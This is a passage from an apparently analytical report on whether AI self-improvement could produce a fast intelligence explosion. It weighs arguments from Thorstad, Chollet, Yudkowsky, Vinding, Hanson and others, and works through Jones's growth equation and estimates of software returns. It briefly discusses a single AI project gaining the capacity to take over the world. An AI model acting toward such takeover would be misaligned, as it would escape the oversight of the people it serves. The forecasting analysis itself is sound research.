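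Thorstad's second reason is another form of the Hard Intelligence Hypothesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

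Thorstad thinks the main cause of the decline is "a feature of problems, not agents". Once someone has made the easy discoveries, the rest are harder for whoever comes next, even better researchers. He grants that part of the decline comes from the growing amount that each human has to learn before reaching the frontier, and that AI could learn it much faster. He adds that the growing difficulty of problems may hardly matter for a small advance beyond present knowledge, but it matters for an advance of many orders of magnitude, because a small loss at each step compounds.

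Thorstad uses the same evidence against Bostrom's claim that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, which he traces to a supposition that systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort. But according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, and unless it falls, Bostrom's equation gives exponential growth at best.

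This refutes Bostrom's assumption but doesn't rule out an explosion. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold increase over that period means each doubling was only about 14% harder than the last, while the tier test requires each to be more than twice as hard. If research effort had doubled every time chip capacity did, progress would have accelerated despite the rising difficulty. Thorstad therefore needs his fifth reason, that doubling hardware produces much less than a doubling in intelligence.

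Thorstad relies here on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a 2022 paper by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso. The paper examines chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance on the usual measures, such as Elo ratings in chess and Go, rose only linearly. Thorstad adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would be about 33 million times as intelligent as they were fifty years earlier, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He invites anyone who dislikes his measures to propose others that show steady exponential gains, and says nobody has produced a plausible one.

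### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

One such measure, the odds of winning, can already be calculated from chess players' Elo ratings. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the straight line that impressed Felten and Thorstad is an exponential curve when progress is measured by those odds. Ord complains that papers cause confusion when they contrast linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, since progress in chess can correctly be called either linear or exponential.

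Felten puts the historical gain at about 50 Elo points a year. That raises the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 33% a year, so strength measured by those odds doubles about every 2.4 years. He puts the growth of computing power at about 60% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Strength and computing power therefore both grew exponentially, but strength grew more slowly. If better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware, as he suggests, the combined inputs doubled roughly every nine months, and strength grew with about the 0.3 power of the inputs.

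As Thorstad argues, performance rises more slowly than the resources that produce it, and this is true on both scales. He also infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially. That inference doesn't hold on the strength scale, where exponential growth in inputs was enough.

Felten anticipated the objection eight years before Ord's paper. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he describes a rating he calls ExpElo, the exponential of Elo, which makes exactly the same predictions about who will win. He accepts that computer chess has improved exponentially on this scale, but argues that Elo is the natural one, because chess officials adopted it long before the present debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide. This is a fair point about what chess players find useful, but it gives little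 reason to think that equal steps in Elo are equal steps in the ability to design machines.

He also argues that progress in chess will soon level off on either scale, because a program can't do better than perfect play. He cites an estimate that perfect play corresponds to a rating of about 3,600, when the best programs of the time were already rated 3,400 to 3,500. Chess has this limit because every position has a best move. It is much less obvious that research has a limit so close to human ability.

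A reader replied to Felten that chess only puts players in order, so any numbers attached to the order are arbitrary. Felten said this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognizing images. Error rates have the same problem. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, its accuracy rises by smaller amounts each time, from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, while the average number of tasks it attempts per failure doubles from 10 to 20 to 40. Ord uses a similar comparison to show that one measure of a system can go to infinity while another measure of the same system reaches 100%.

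Current measures of AI have the same problem. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares an index from the research group Epoch AI with the evaluator METR's time horizons, which measure an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. The same years of progress form a shallow straight line on Epoch's index and a steep exponential on METR's time horizons. If time horizon measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

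Whether growth in Felten's model is "barely more than linear" depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. If T log T describes growth on a scale like Elo, then growth on the corresponding strength scale is like T^T, which is faster than exponential.

The scale used to measure intelligence should fit the purpose. In a second post from 2014, Naam used a reader's model that defined intelligence as the ability to do AI research. On that scale, a system at 2 does the same research as a system at 1 in half the time. We can't use chess ratings to place a system on this scale, because chess programs don't do AI research. We can't use accuracy on a test either. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, defends the explosion hypothesis. In a discussion of the paper, a commenter objects that language models need exponentially more computing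 power for linear gains in accuracy. The reply is that running a second AI researcher isn't meant to make the first more accurate, since the two can work on different problems. The commenter answers that identical copies would share the same blind spots, so their output would grow more slowly than their number. This disagreement is about research output, which a theory of takeoff needs to measure.

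### Rising difficulty does the defeating

If intelligence means research ability, the first premise is true by definition, because a more capable system does research faster. This premise can't rule out a fast takeoff, since an intelligence explosion depends on it, and people who expect an explosion accept it too, as Chalmers does in his proportionality thesis. The premises about the handover and about skipping steps rule out a sudden jump, but Solomonoff's machines satisfy both and still improve at a runaway pace. The case for slow progress therefore depends on the remaining premise, that difficulty rises.

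Both sides accept a weak form of the claim that improvements get harder to make. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the feedback loop with tools from economics and treats diminishing returns as the obstacle that an explosion has to overcome. In its model, each improvement takes more research effort than the last, but an explosion still follows if the returns to research are high enough. In a discussion under Riley Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a defender of Thorstad's paper agrees that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since stronger assumptions about growth can always offset them. The defender reads Thorstad as arguing that those stronger assumptions need justification, and that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't provided it.

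So both sides can agree that improvement gets harder and that better systems improve faster, and still disagree about which effect is larger. Which one is larger may also change as the system improves. Suppose each of the first five doublings after the handover is 1.41 times as hard as the one before, and each later doubling is four times as hard as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the system becomes 32 times as capable in 2.8 years, and the next 32-fold gain takes another 15.5 years.

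## The view that the limits lie outside intelligence

A third group of skeptics denies that intelligence is the scarce input to research. A system no better than one researcher could still run as thousands of copies, which was a problem for the argument that little changes at the handover. These skeptics reply that research is mainly short of other things, so the copies would soon be waiting for chips, experiments or data.

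### Chollet's essay

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Yudkowsky answered before the end of the year in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Chollet argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. An octopus is good at living as an octopus, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. As far as anyone knows, children who grow up without human company never acquire normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words. Chollet therefore compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which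 doesn't raise output if the rest of the line stays the same.

On this view, a whole civilization builds AI with its books, computers and accumulated science, and individual brains were "never a significant bottleneck." People have long used better tools to make better tools, and Chollet thinks that loop has produced roughly linear progress and expects AI to continue it. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real and that any problem-solving process can go faster. But he says no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another part the bottleneck.

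### Yudkowsky's reply

Part of Chollet's case is that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats chance when we average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds without patterns, and we don't live in one. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. Suppose one program always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads. Another uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, the second program predicts almost as well as the first after a couple of hundred flips. It can also learn that a different coin lands heads only 7% of the time, while the first program would still predict 73%.

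Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience of its environment, but he denies that this means it needs a lot. An AI might learn to control an octopus's body in three days, and nothing in Chollet's argument shows that it would need thirty years. Isolated children don't settle the matter either. Almost every child in our evolutionary past grew up among people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could manage without them, though an engineer might have reason to design one that could.

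Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks human brains are too similar for this to be a useful test, since Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than normal or 10,000 times as fast. By the same reasoning, someone who looked only at the smartest chimpanzees could conclude that no human would ever reach the Moon.

Yudkowsky's favorite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days, without studying any human games, it surpassed everything people had worked out about Go. Yudkowsky asks why an AI couldn't surpass human knowledge of how to do science in a similar way. But Go is an unusually favorable case, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and at great speed, so the program needed no data from the outside world. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that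 a machine can sometimes do without accumulated culture, but much weaker evidence about fields where new observations come from a laboratory.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet is strongest against the claim that brains were never a bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times as fast as usual but have ordinary computers. If Chollet were right, AI would progress no faster. Yudkowsky guesses that it would progress about 50 times as fast, because the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guesses that ordinary researchers with computers 1,000 times as fast would progress at most five times as fast.

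These numbers are guesses, and a critic can reasonably choose lower ones, since every computer would seem a million times slower to researchers who think a million times as fast as we do. Still, Chollet's wording requires a speedup close to 1, which is hard to believe. A milder version of his view could accept a speedup of five. Progress that would otherwise take ten years would then take two. It would take ten weeks if Yudkowsky is right, and only that would be a fast takeoff. So other inputs could matter most even if thinking is also important.

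Chollet's remaining evidence is that science has advanced at a steady pace despite exponentially growing investment. Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially, and that people find ways around shortages that would otherwise have stopped growth long ago. He broadly agrees about recent science but blames human institutions. Steady progress despite growing investment could also mean that discoveries are getting harder, so it doesn't show that science is short of anything other than intelligence.

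### An explosion of the whole economy

The philosopher Magnus Vinding contrasts two models of growth. In the first, individual cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to technological and economic progress, so growth explodes once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks. In the second, cognitive ability is one important bottleneck among many, alongside others such as manufacturing and energy, so machines that think better than people help growth continue without transforming it.

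Vinding prefers the second model. He argues that human brains have hardly changed in 20,000 years, so better tools and culture must account for most of the progress since then. Yudkowsky also starts from the premise that brains have hardly changed, but he concludes that history is a poor guide to what would happen if they improved. Vinding also notes that computers have been vastly superhuman at some tasks for decades, while world economic growth fell from above 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. He calls this weak evidence, and it may be very weak because people still do the mental work that computers can't. If progress depends on that work, human thinking can remain the main bottleneck until machines take over nearly all of it.

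Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, borrows an example from Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, so better chips help it design the next ones. Yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding adds that even a company this large depends on the rest of the economy for almost everything it uses. Naam is still skeptical about self-improving AI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

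Vinding then supposes that human programmers are the main bottleneck and that the number of agents writing better software suddenly grows a millionfold. Hardware production and energy would soon limit what these agents could do, and removing those limits would mean advancing the entire economy. He concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that economic growth has sped up sharply before, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will again.

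An economic explosion is at least conceivable, because hardware can be part of the feedback loop. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes a route in which AI researchers design better hardware, which runs more AI researchers, who then improve the hardware again. Overall capabilities could explode this way even if no single system became more intelligent on the same hardware. This requires that adding researchers speeds up hardware research and that the research does not become steeply harder.

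Much also depends on what Vinding means by "soon". Software can improve without new factories, so if AI can become a thousand times as capable on existing computers, a fast takeoff could be over before the supply of chips mattered. If it can become only three times as capable, Vinding is right that the rest of the economy would set the pace.

### One project against the world

Hanson has a narrower objection. In a review of Bostrom's book on his blog Overcoming Bias, he accepts that smarter machines may greatly increase economic growth, but he doubts there will be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes in a few weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

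He thinks of intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, which requires thousands of good modules, or specialized parts. A project would have to improve a large share of them to become much more intelligent overall. Everyone else is trying to improve similar modules, and usually sells access to the results. A secretive project could keep its own improvements to itself, but would lose the income from selling them. If better software makes it easier to write software, that helps the project's competitors nearly as much as it helps the project.

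Overcoming Bias compares Bostrom's scenario to what a blacksmith in the year 1000 might imagine if he heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal. He might think he could forge an industry by himself, but real industry took thousands of inventions and thousands of people.

Later evidence has counted against the part about modules. In an earlier debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson dismissed the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Large language models have since learned a wide range of skills this way, without anyone writing a module for each one. His point about competitors is stronger, since a project with a thousandth of the world's research capacity must be about a thousand times as productive to keep up with everyone else combined. But that point concerns who would benefit from a takeoff. It doesn't rule out a fast one,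 because many companies could improve together at an explosive pace.

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, more tentatively suggests that if intelligence means the ability to do applied science, improving it takes very diverse skills and access to real-world resources. This argument doesn't depend on how minds are built. An AI that writes excellent code might be poor at running a laboratory, and the work would then go at the laboratory's pace. His point applies more clearly to the growth of AI's practical power than to AI research, much of which is done on computers.

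### Running short of data

The data an AI learns from is one resource that even research on computers can't do without. Benthall argues that better prediction is part of becoming more intelligent, and asks how far a system could improve its predictions by modifying itself. He uses Bayes' rule for the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

A system can improve its use of this rule in four ways:

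- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better prior, P(H), which is its belief before seeing the data. But it has no intelligent way to choose a better one without evidence.
- It can get better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from the environment.

A coin that lands heads 73% of the time shows why data matters so much. After 100 flips, even a perfect reasoner's estimate of that rate will typically be off by about four percentage points. Thinking harder about the same flips won't reduce the error. Cutting it to a tenth of that size takes about 10,000 flips.

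The argument is sound for a system that already reasons almost perfectly, but it doesn't show how close any real system is to that point. Benthall also lists the difficulty of getting more data as unknown. He concludes that an explosion is very unlikely, but this depends on data and hardware becoming harder to get as the system improves, which he presents as a possibility. He says the argument isn't decisive.

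AI systems do seem to have room to use data better. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo's driverless cars needed. The comparison leaves out the years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, but it still suggests that systems could learn from far less data than they now need.

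The article presents a dispute about how quickly AI could close this gap. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, thinks a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion from the start. AI research requires skills such as choosing promising experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. He thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use them. Delays like these could add several years to a takeoff.

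Peter McIntyre sees a similar problem in current work. His company, Trajectory Labs, depends on a small number of human experts to design the simulated environments in which AI systems practice tasks. AI-generated data may not remove this dependence, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world setting can't produce realistic data about it. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because safety limits how quickly developers can test them on real roads.

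Tom Davidson, one of two defenders of the explosion hypothesis who co-wrote *Rebooting the singularity*, expects much shorter delays. According to Transformer, he thinks automated researchers would probably soon discover a learning algorithm about as efficient as a human's. Once an AI could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery, it could apply the same method to other fields and would need only a little real-world data to check that it worked. An AI can already generate its own training data in mathematics and code, because checking an answer is easier than finding it.

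Both sides agree that current methods need new ideas, so they disagree mainly about how soon an AI could find them. Reed suspects that an automated researcher would be worst at inventing new approaches. If so, the shortage of data would last because the AI wasn't intelligent enough to get around it, so the limit set by data would depend partly on the AI's intelligence.

### Lossy self-improvement

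In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to its own development, but thinks friction will make progress look more linear than exponential. He splits the usual account of AI self-improvement into three assumptions: AI can keep improving itself, each generation brings larger improvements than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency.

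AI agents are best at narrow goals, such as reducing a model's error on a test. This is one source of friction, because a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful, and the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says that more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance.

Extra agents also add less and less. Copies of the same model tend to suggest the same solutions, and they still need supervision. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a computation runs on many processors. If 10% of the work has to happen in sequence, ten processors make it about five times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast.

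Finally, people decide which projects get computing power, and Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI full control over billions of dollars' worth of it. He thinks this slows progress only slightly.

Interconnects is a weaker case against the scarce-input claim than it appears. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers, together with the time it takes to run experiments. But intuition about research is a form of intelligence. If AI research lacks it, adding thousands of mediocre agents won't help much, but an AI with excellent judgment might help a great deal. Lambert doubts that models will get that far, because research has too many possible directions and no single goal to optimize, but this is a claim about how hard good judgment is to build. Of the limits he describes, only the experiments and the politics lie outside intelligence.

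### Why the two objections don't add up

People who doubt a fast takeoff sometimes make two arguments that weaken each other. They say that an AI can improve only as fast as its own intelligence allows, and also that intelligence isn't what limits progress. But the more of the delay comes from experiments, the less of it can come from the system's own level of intelligence. Suppose a new generation of AI takes twelve months to develop. If eleven of those months are thinking and one is experiments, a system that thinks twice as fast finishes in six and a half months. If one month is thinking and eleven are experiments, it finishes in eleven and a half.

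In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the system's intelligence, the view that outside limits slow improvement is a claim about k and is compatible with a high p. The view that the system's own intelligence is the limit is correct only if p is below 1. If compute were the scarce input, buying more computers would raise k but wouldn't change p, which reflects how quickly further improvements get harder.

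Rising difficulty and outside limits can both be real. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats them as separate ways for a software-driven explosion to fail, so someone who is unsure about both should doubt an explosion more than someone who worries about only one. But evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't show that experiments are the bottleneck, nor does a shortage of chips show that p is below 1.

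Defenders of a fast takeoff reply that a more capable system may need fewer outside resources for the same gain. It could choose more informative experiments, learn more from each one and train its successors with less computation. Yudkowsky's fast researchers do this when they switch to smaller experiments, and so does Davidson's efficient learner. However, the savings have to outpace the growing demands of each new step. Suppose experiments for the first doubling of capability take six months and nothing else causes delay. Ten doublings then take about 27 months if each needs 20% less experiment time than the one before, but 13 years if each needs 20% more.

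## Whether capability grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement

Economists have a standard model for comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the next improvement gets harder. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones and can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Several recent models of self-improving AI start from Jones's equation, and much of the current debate about an intelligence explosion is over which numbers to put into it.

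### Jones's equation

In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, ten times as many researchers make progress only about four times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a team of fixed size achieves the same percentage improvement every year. At β = 0.5, its annual percentage improvement halves each time the technology becomes four times as good.

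With a fixed number of human researchers, the feedback exponent p is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Progress stays exponential only if the number of researchers grows exponentially.

AI could change this by supplying the labor. Suppose A is the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Labor is then L = CA, where C is the amount of compute. Substituting this into the equation gives

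dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, p = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r, called the software returns, is the number of times software output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Researchers can estimate r from years when humans did all the work. For the technology to improve at a steady percentage rate, growth in labor must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The technology's growth rate is then λ/β times labor's growth rate, so r is the technology's growth rate divided by labor's.

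Efficiency also avoids some of the scale problems that affect chess ratings and test scores. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and halving that compute means the same thing at every level. By one simple measure, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model as good as GPT-2 in 2026 than in 2019, a doubling about every nine months.

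This model is limited because its researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. Ord says it really describes an "efficiency explosion", or a labor explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since an AI could also work on its own intelligence whenever that was a better use of its time. The model also assumes that AI does all the research. Ord notes that Davidson and Thomas Houlden have modeled a mix of human and AI labor, in which AI's share rises as it becomes more efficient.

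### A return just above 1

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2, growth accelerates, and the equation gives infinite efficiency at a finite date. But p is only 1.1, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes a little over eleven months, and the first five take 4.4 years in total, compared with five years without acceleration. Someone living through this would find it hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

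In general, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The table uses λ = 0.6 and gives total times as multiples of the time taken by the first doubling.

| r | Each doubling takes | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.52 times as long | 13.6 | 122 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 times as long | 6.2 | 16.7 |
| 1 | the same time | 5 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 4.4 | 7.5 |
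| 2 | 0.81 times as long | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 0.73 times as long | 2.9 | 3.6 |

Over five doublings, raising r from 0.8 to 2 cuts the total time by less than half. The length of the first doubling can easily matter more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They think the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. Once AI can do all the research, a company could use the computers that trained it to run perhaps millions of copies, and they guess that the doubling time would then fall to a month or two.

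If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves 32-fold in ten months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 3 instead, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five.

These figures leave out duplicated effort, which would weaken both the slowdown and the acceleration. At λ = 0.6, each doubling in the first case would take about 20% longer than the last instead of 35% longer, and in the second case about 24% less time instead of 37% less. Duplication would also reduce the initial jump, because a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only about 63 times as fast.

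So r above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff.

The equation also makes the border at 1 look sharper than it may be. Ord considers a case where the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A. Growth is then faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total. Jones's equation has no such middle case, because Jones assumes that difficulty follows a power of A.

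### Harder ideas and high returns in chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on rising difficulty. It is the source of Thorstad's figure that doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the more general finding that the exponent 1 − β is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed more and more research.

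But the figures for chips imply a high r. With continuous compounding, an eighteen-fold rise over 43 years is growth of nearly 7% a year, and capacity that doubles every two years grows at about 35%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5. Forethought reports similar estimates by Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, and warns that they may be somewhat too high.

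Chip progress hasn't run away because people do the research, and better chips don't produce more people. If chips could supply all the labor needed to design and make their successors, an r of 5 would be far more than enough for runaway progress.

### Estimates for software

The simplest estimate for software uses the same division. Forethought starts with a study of many kinds of algorithm, in which the median one became about 28% more efficient each year on problems with a lot of data. Dividing that rate by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, around 7% a year over several decades, gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson rightly advise particular caution with this figure, since most programmers don't work on making basic algorithms more efficient.

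Epoch AI's researchers Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did a more careful analysis, fitting Jones's model to data from several fields. As Forethought reports them, the central estimates are:

| Kind of software | r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 1.6 |
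| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical puzzles) | 3.5 |

For image recognition, the analysis measures effort by the number of researchers. The 5th to 95th percentiles for r run from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with progress either slowing down or exploding. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r for language models was at least as high.

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson described Epoch's evidence on image recognition as "pretty borderline", with each doubling of efficiency taking slightly less than twice the effort of the one before. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws on the later survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, and concludes that software returns may be high enough for explosive growth, but the evidence isn't conclusive. These assessments all rely on one group's estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than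 it would be if they were independent.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the numbers by judgment. Better training methods multiply the gains from fine-tuning, from tools built around a model and from running it faster, which they think could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another factor of two. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while researchers had increasing computing power. Some algorithms work only at a scale that was previously out of reach, and researchers with fixed hardware would run out of these easy discoveries.

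The number 1 is well inside the final range, and the adjustments are about as large as the measured quantity. The upward adjustments also need a matching correction to the inputs. If fine-tuning work has grown faster than the rest of the field, counting its results without counting the growth in its workforce overstates r.

Another problem is that research takes computers as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues define research effort as a combination of human labor, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, and weight the growth of each by its share of spending. They estimate that both staff and chips have roughly tripled each year. Algorithms have also become about three times as efficient each year, so r comes out at 1. Using other published growth rates in the same formula gives very different values of r.

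| Efficiency multiplies each year by | Research effort multiplies each year by | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (initial training of language models) | 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 (the low end for growth in staff, ignoring compute) | 1.6 |
| 10 (a high estimate for all training methods together) | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 (initial training, at the largest scale) | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 (initial training, at small scale) | 3 | 0.4 |

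The last two rows are based on evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. If that is right, some of the apparent software progress depends on having more hardware, and an r measured while hardware grew is too high for a world where hardware stays fixed.

### More researchers than the work can use

All these estimates also assume that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Under Jones's equation, a large enough team could do this in ten minutes, but Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could, because they have to find, make and test changes, usually several times over.

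Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by either research inputs (researchers and their equipment) or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. This technology, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, lets researchers work at the same time without repeating each other. It can also improve, which leads to three cases. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual test of whether r is above 1 still works. If it improves faster than AI software but more slowly than research inputs grow, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate forever.

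If AI software has improved more slowly than the effort put into it, there is no explosion on fixed inputs in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, whether there is an explosion also depends on how quickly research is becoming easier to divide up, which hardly anyone has studied. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and seeing at what point the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

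He also thinks AIs doing research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's records. The AIs' judgment might also improve quickly, which would speed up research without adding more of them. But copies of one model currently share the same biases. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

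### Loops that run through several technologies

The feedback loop discussed so far improves only software, but it can include hardware too. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models loops like this across several research sectors, along with an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone.

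A simplified case with two technologies shows how this works. Suppose AI does all software research and a share s of chip research, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. Growth then accelerates if

r(software) + s × r(chips) > 1

With r at 0.8 for software, software research alone would slow down. But if r for chips is 5 and AI does 5% of chip research, the second term is 0.25 and the total is 1.05. This may help to explain why, in a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

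Six years is well outside this report's definition of a fast takeoff, though the last part of the rise would be much faster than the first. The simplified case also ignores the time needed to turn chip designs into working chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Software is therefore the least likely to sustain acceleration, even though it is the quickest loop, and chip production is the most likely but has to wait for factories.

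Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result therefore depends on automation continuing to spread as well as on returns to research.

### Why Naam thinks the loop is too weak

Naam looked at current data in September 2026 and concluded that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away." He expects AI to improve very rapidly compared with other technologies, and adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be too. He is probably working with Cunningham and colleagues' model, because a chart he uses to illustrate the claim links to a paper from the Elasticity Institute, to which they belong.

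The test in that model is whether the product of three quantities is above 1: r, how much a gain in efficiency raises capability, and how much a gain in capability raises research effort. In the simple version of Jones's equation, the last two multiply to exactly 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers and they do all the research. While research still depends on people and experiments, their product can be much lower.

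Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Doubling efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which they put at about 15% more effort per point. They estimate AI's actual effect over the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no speedup at the start, and use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with a later model. This implies a speedup of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even with a fourfold figure that they think is very likely too high.

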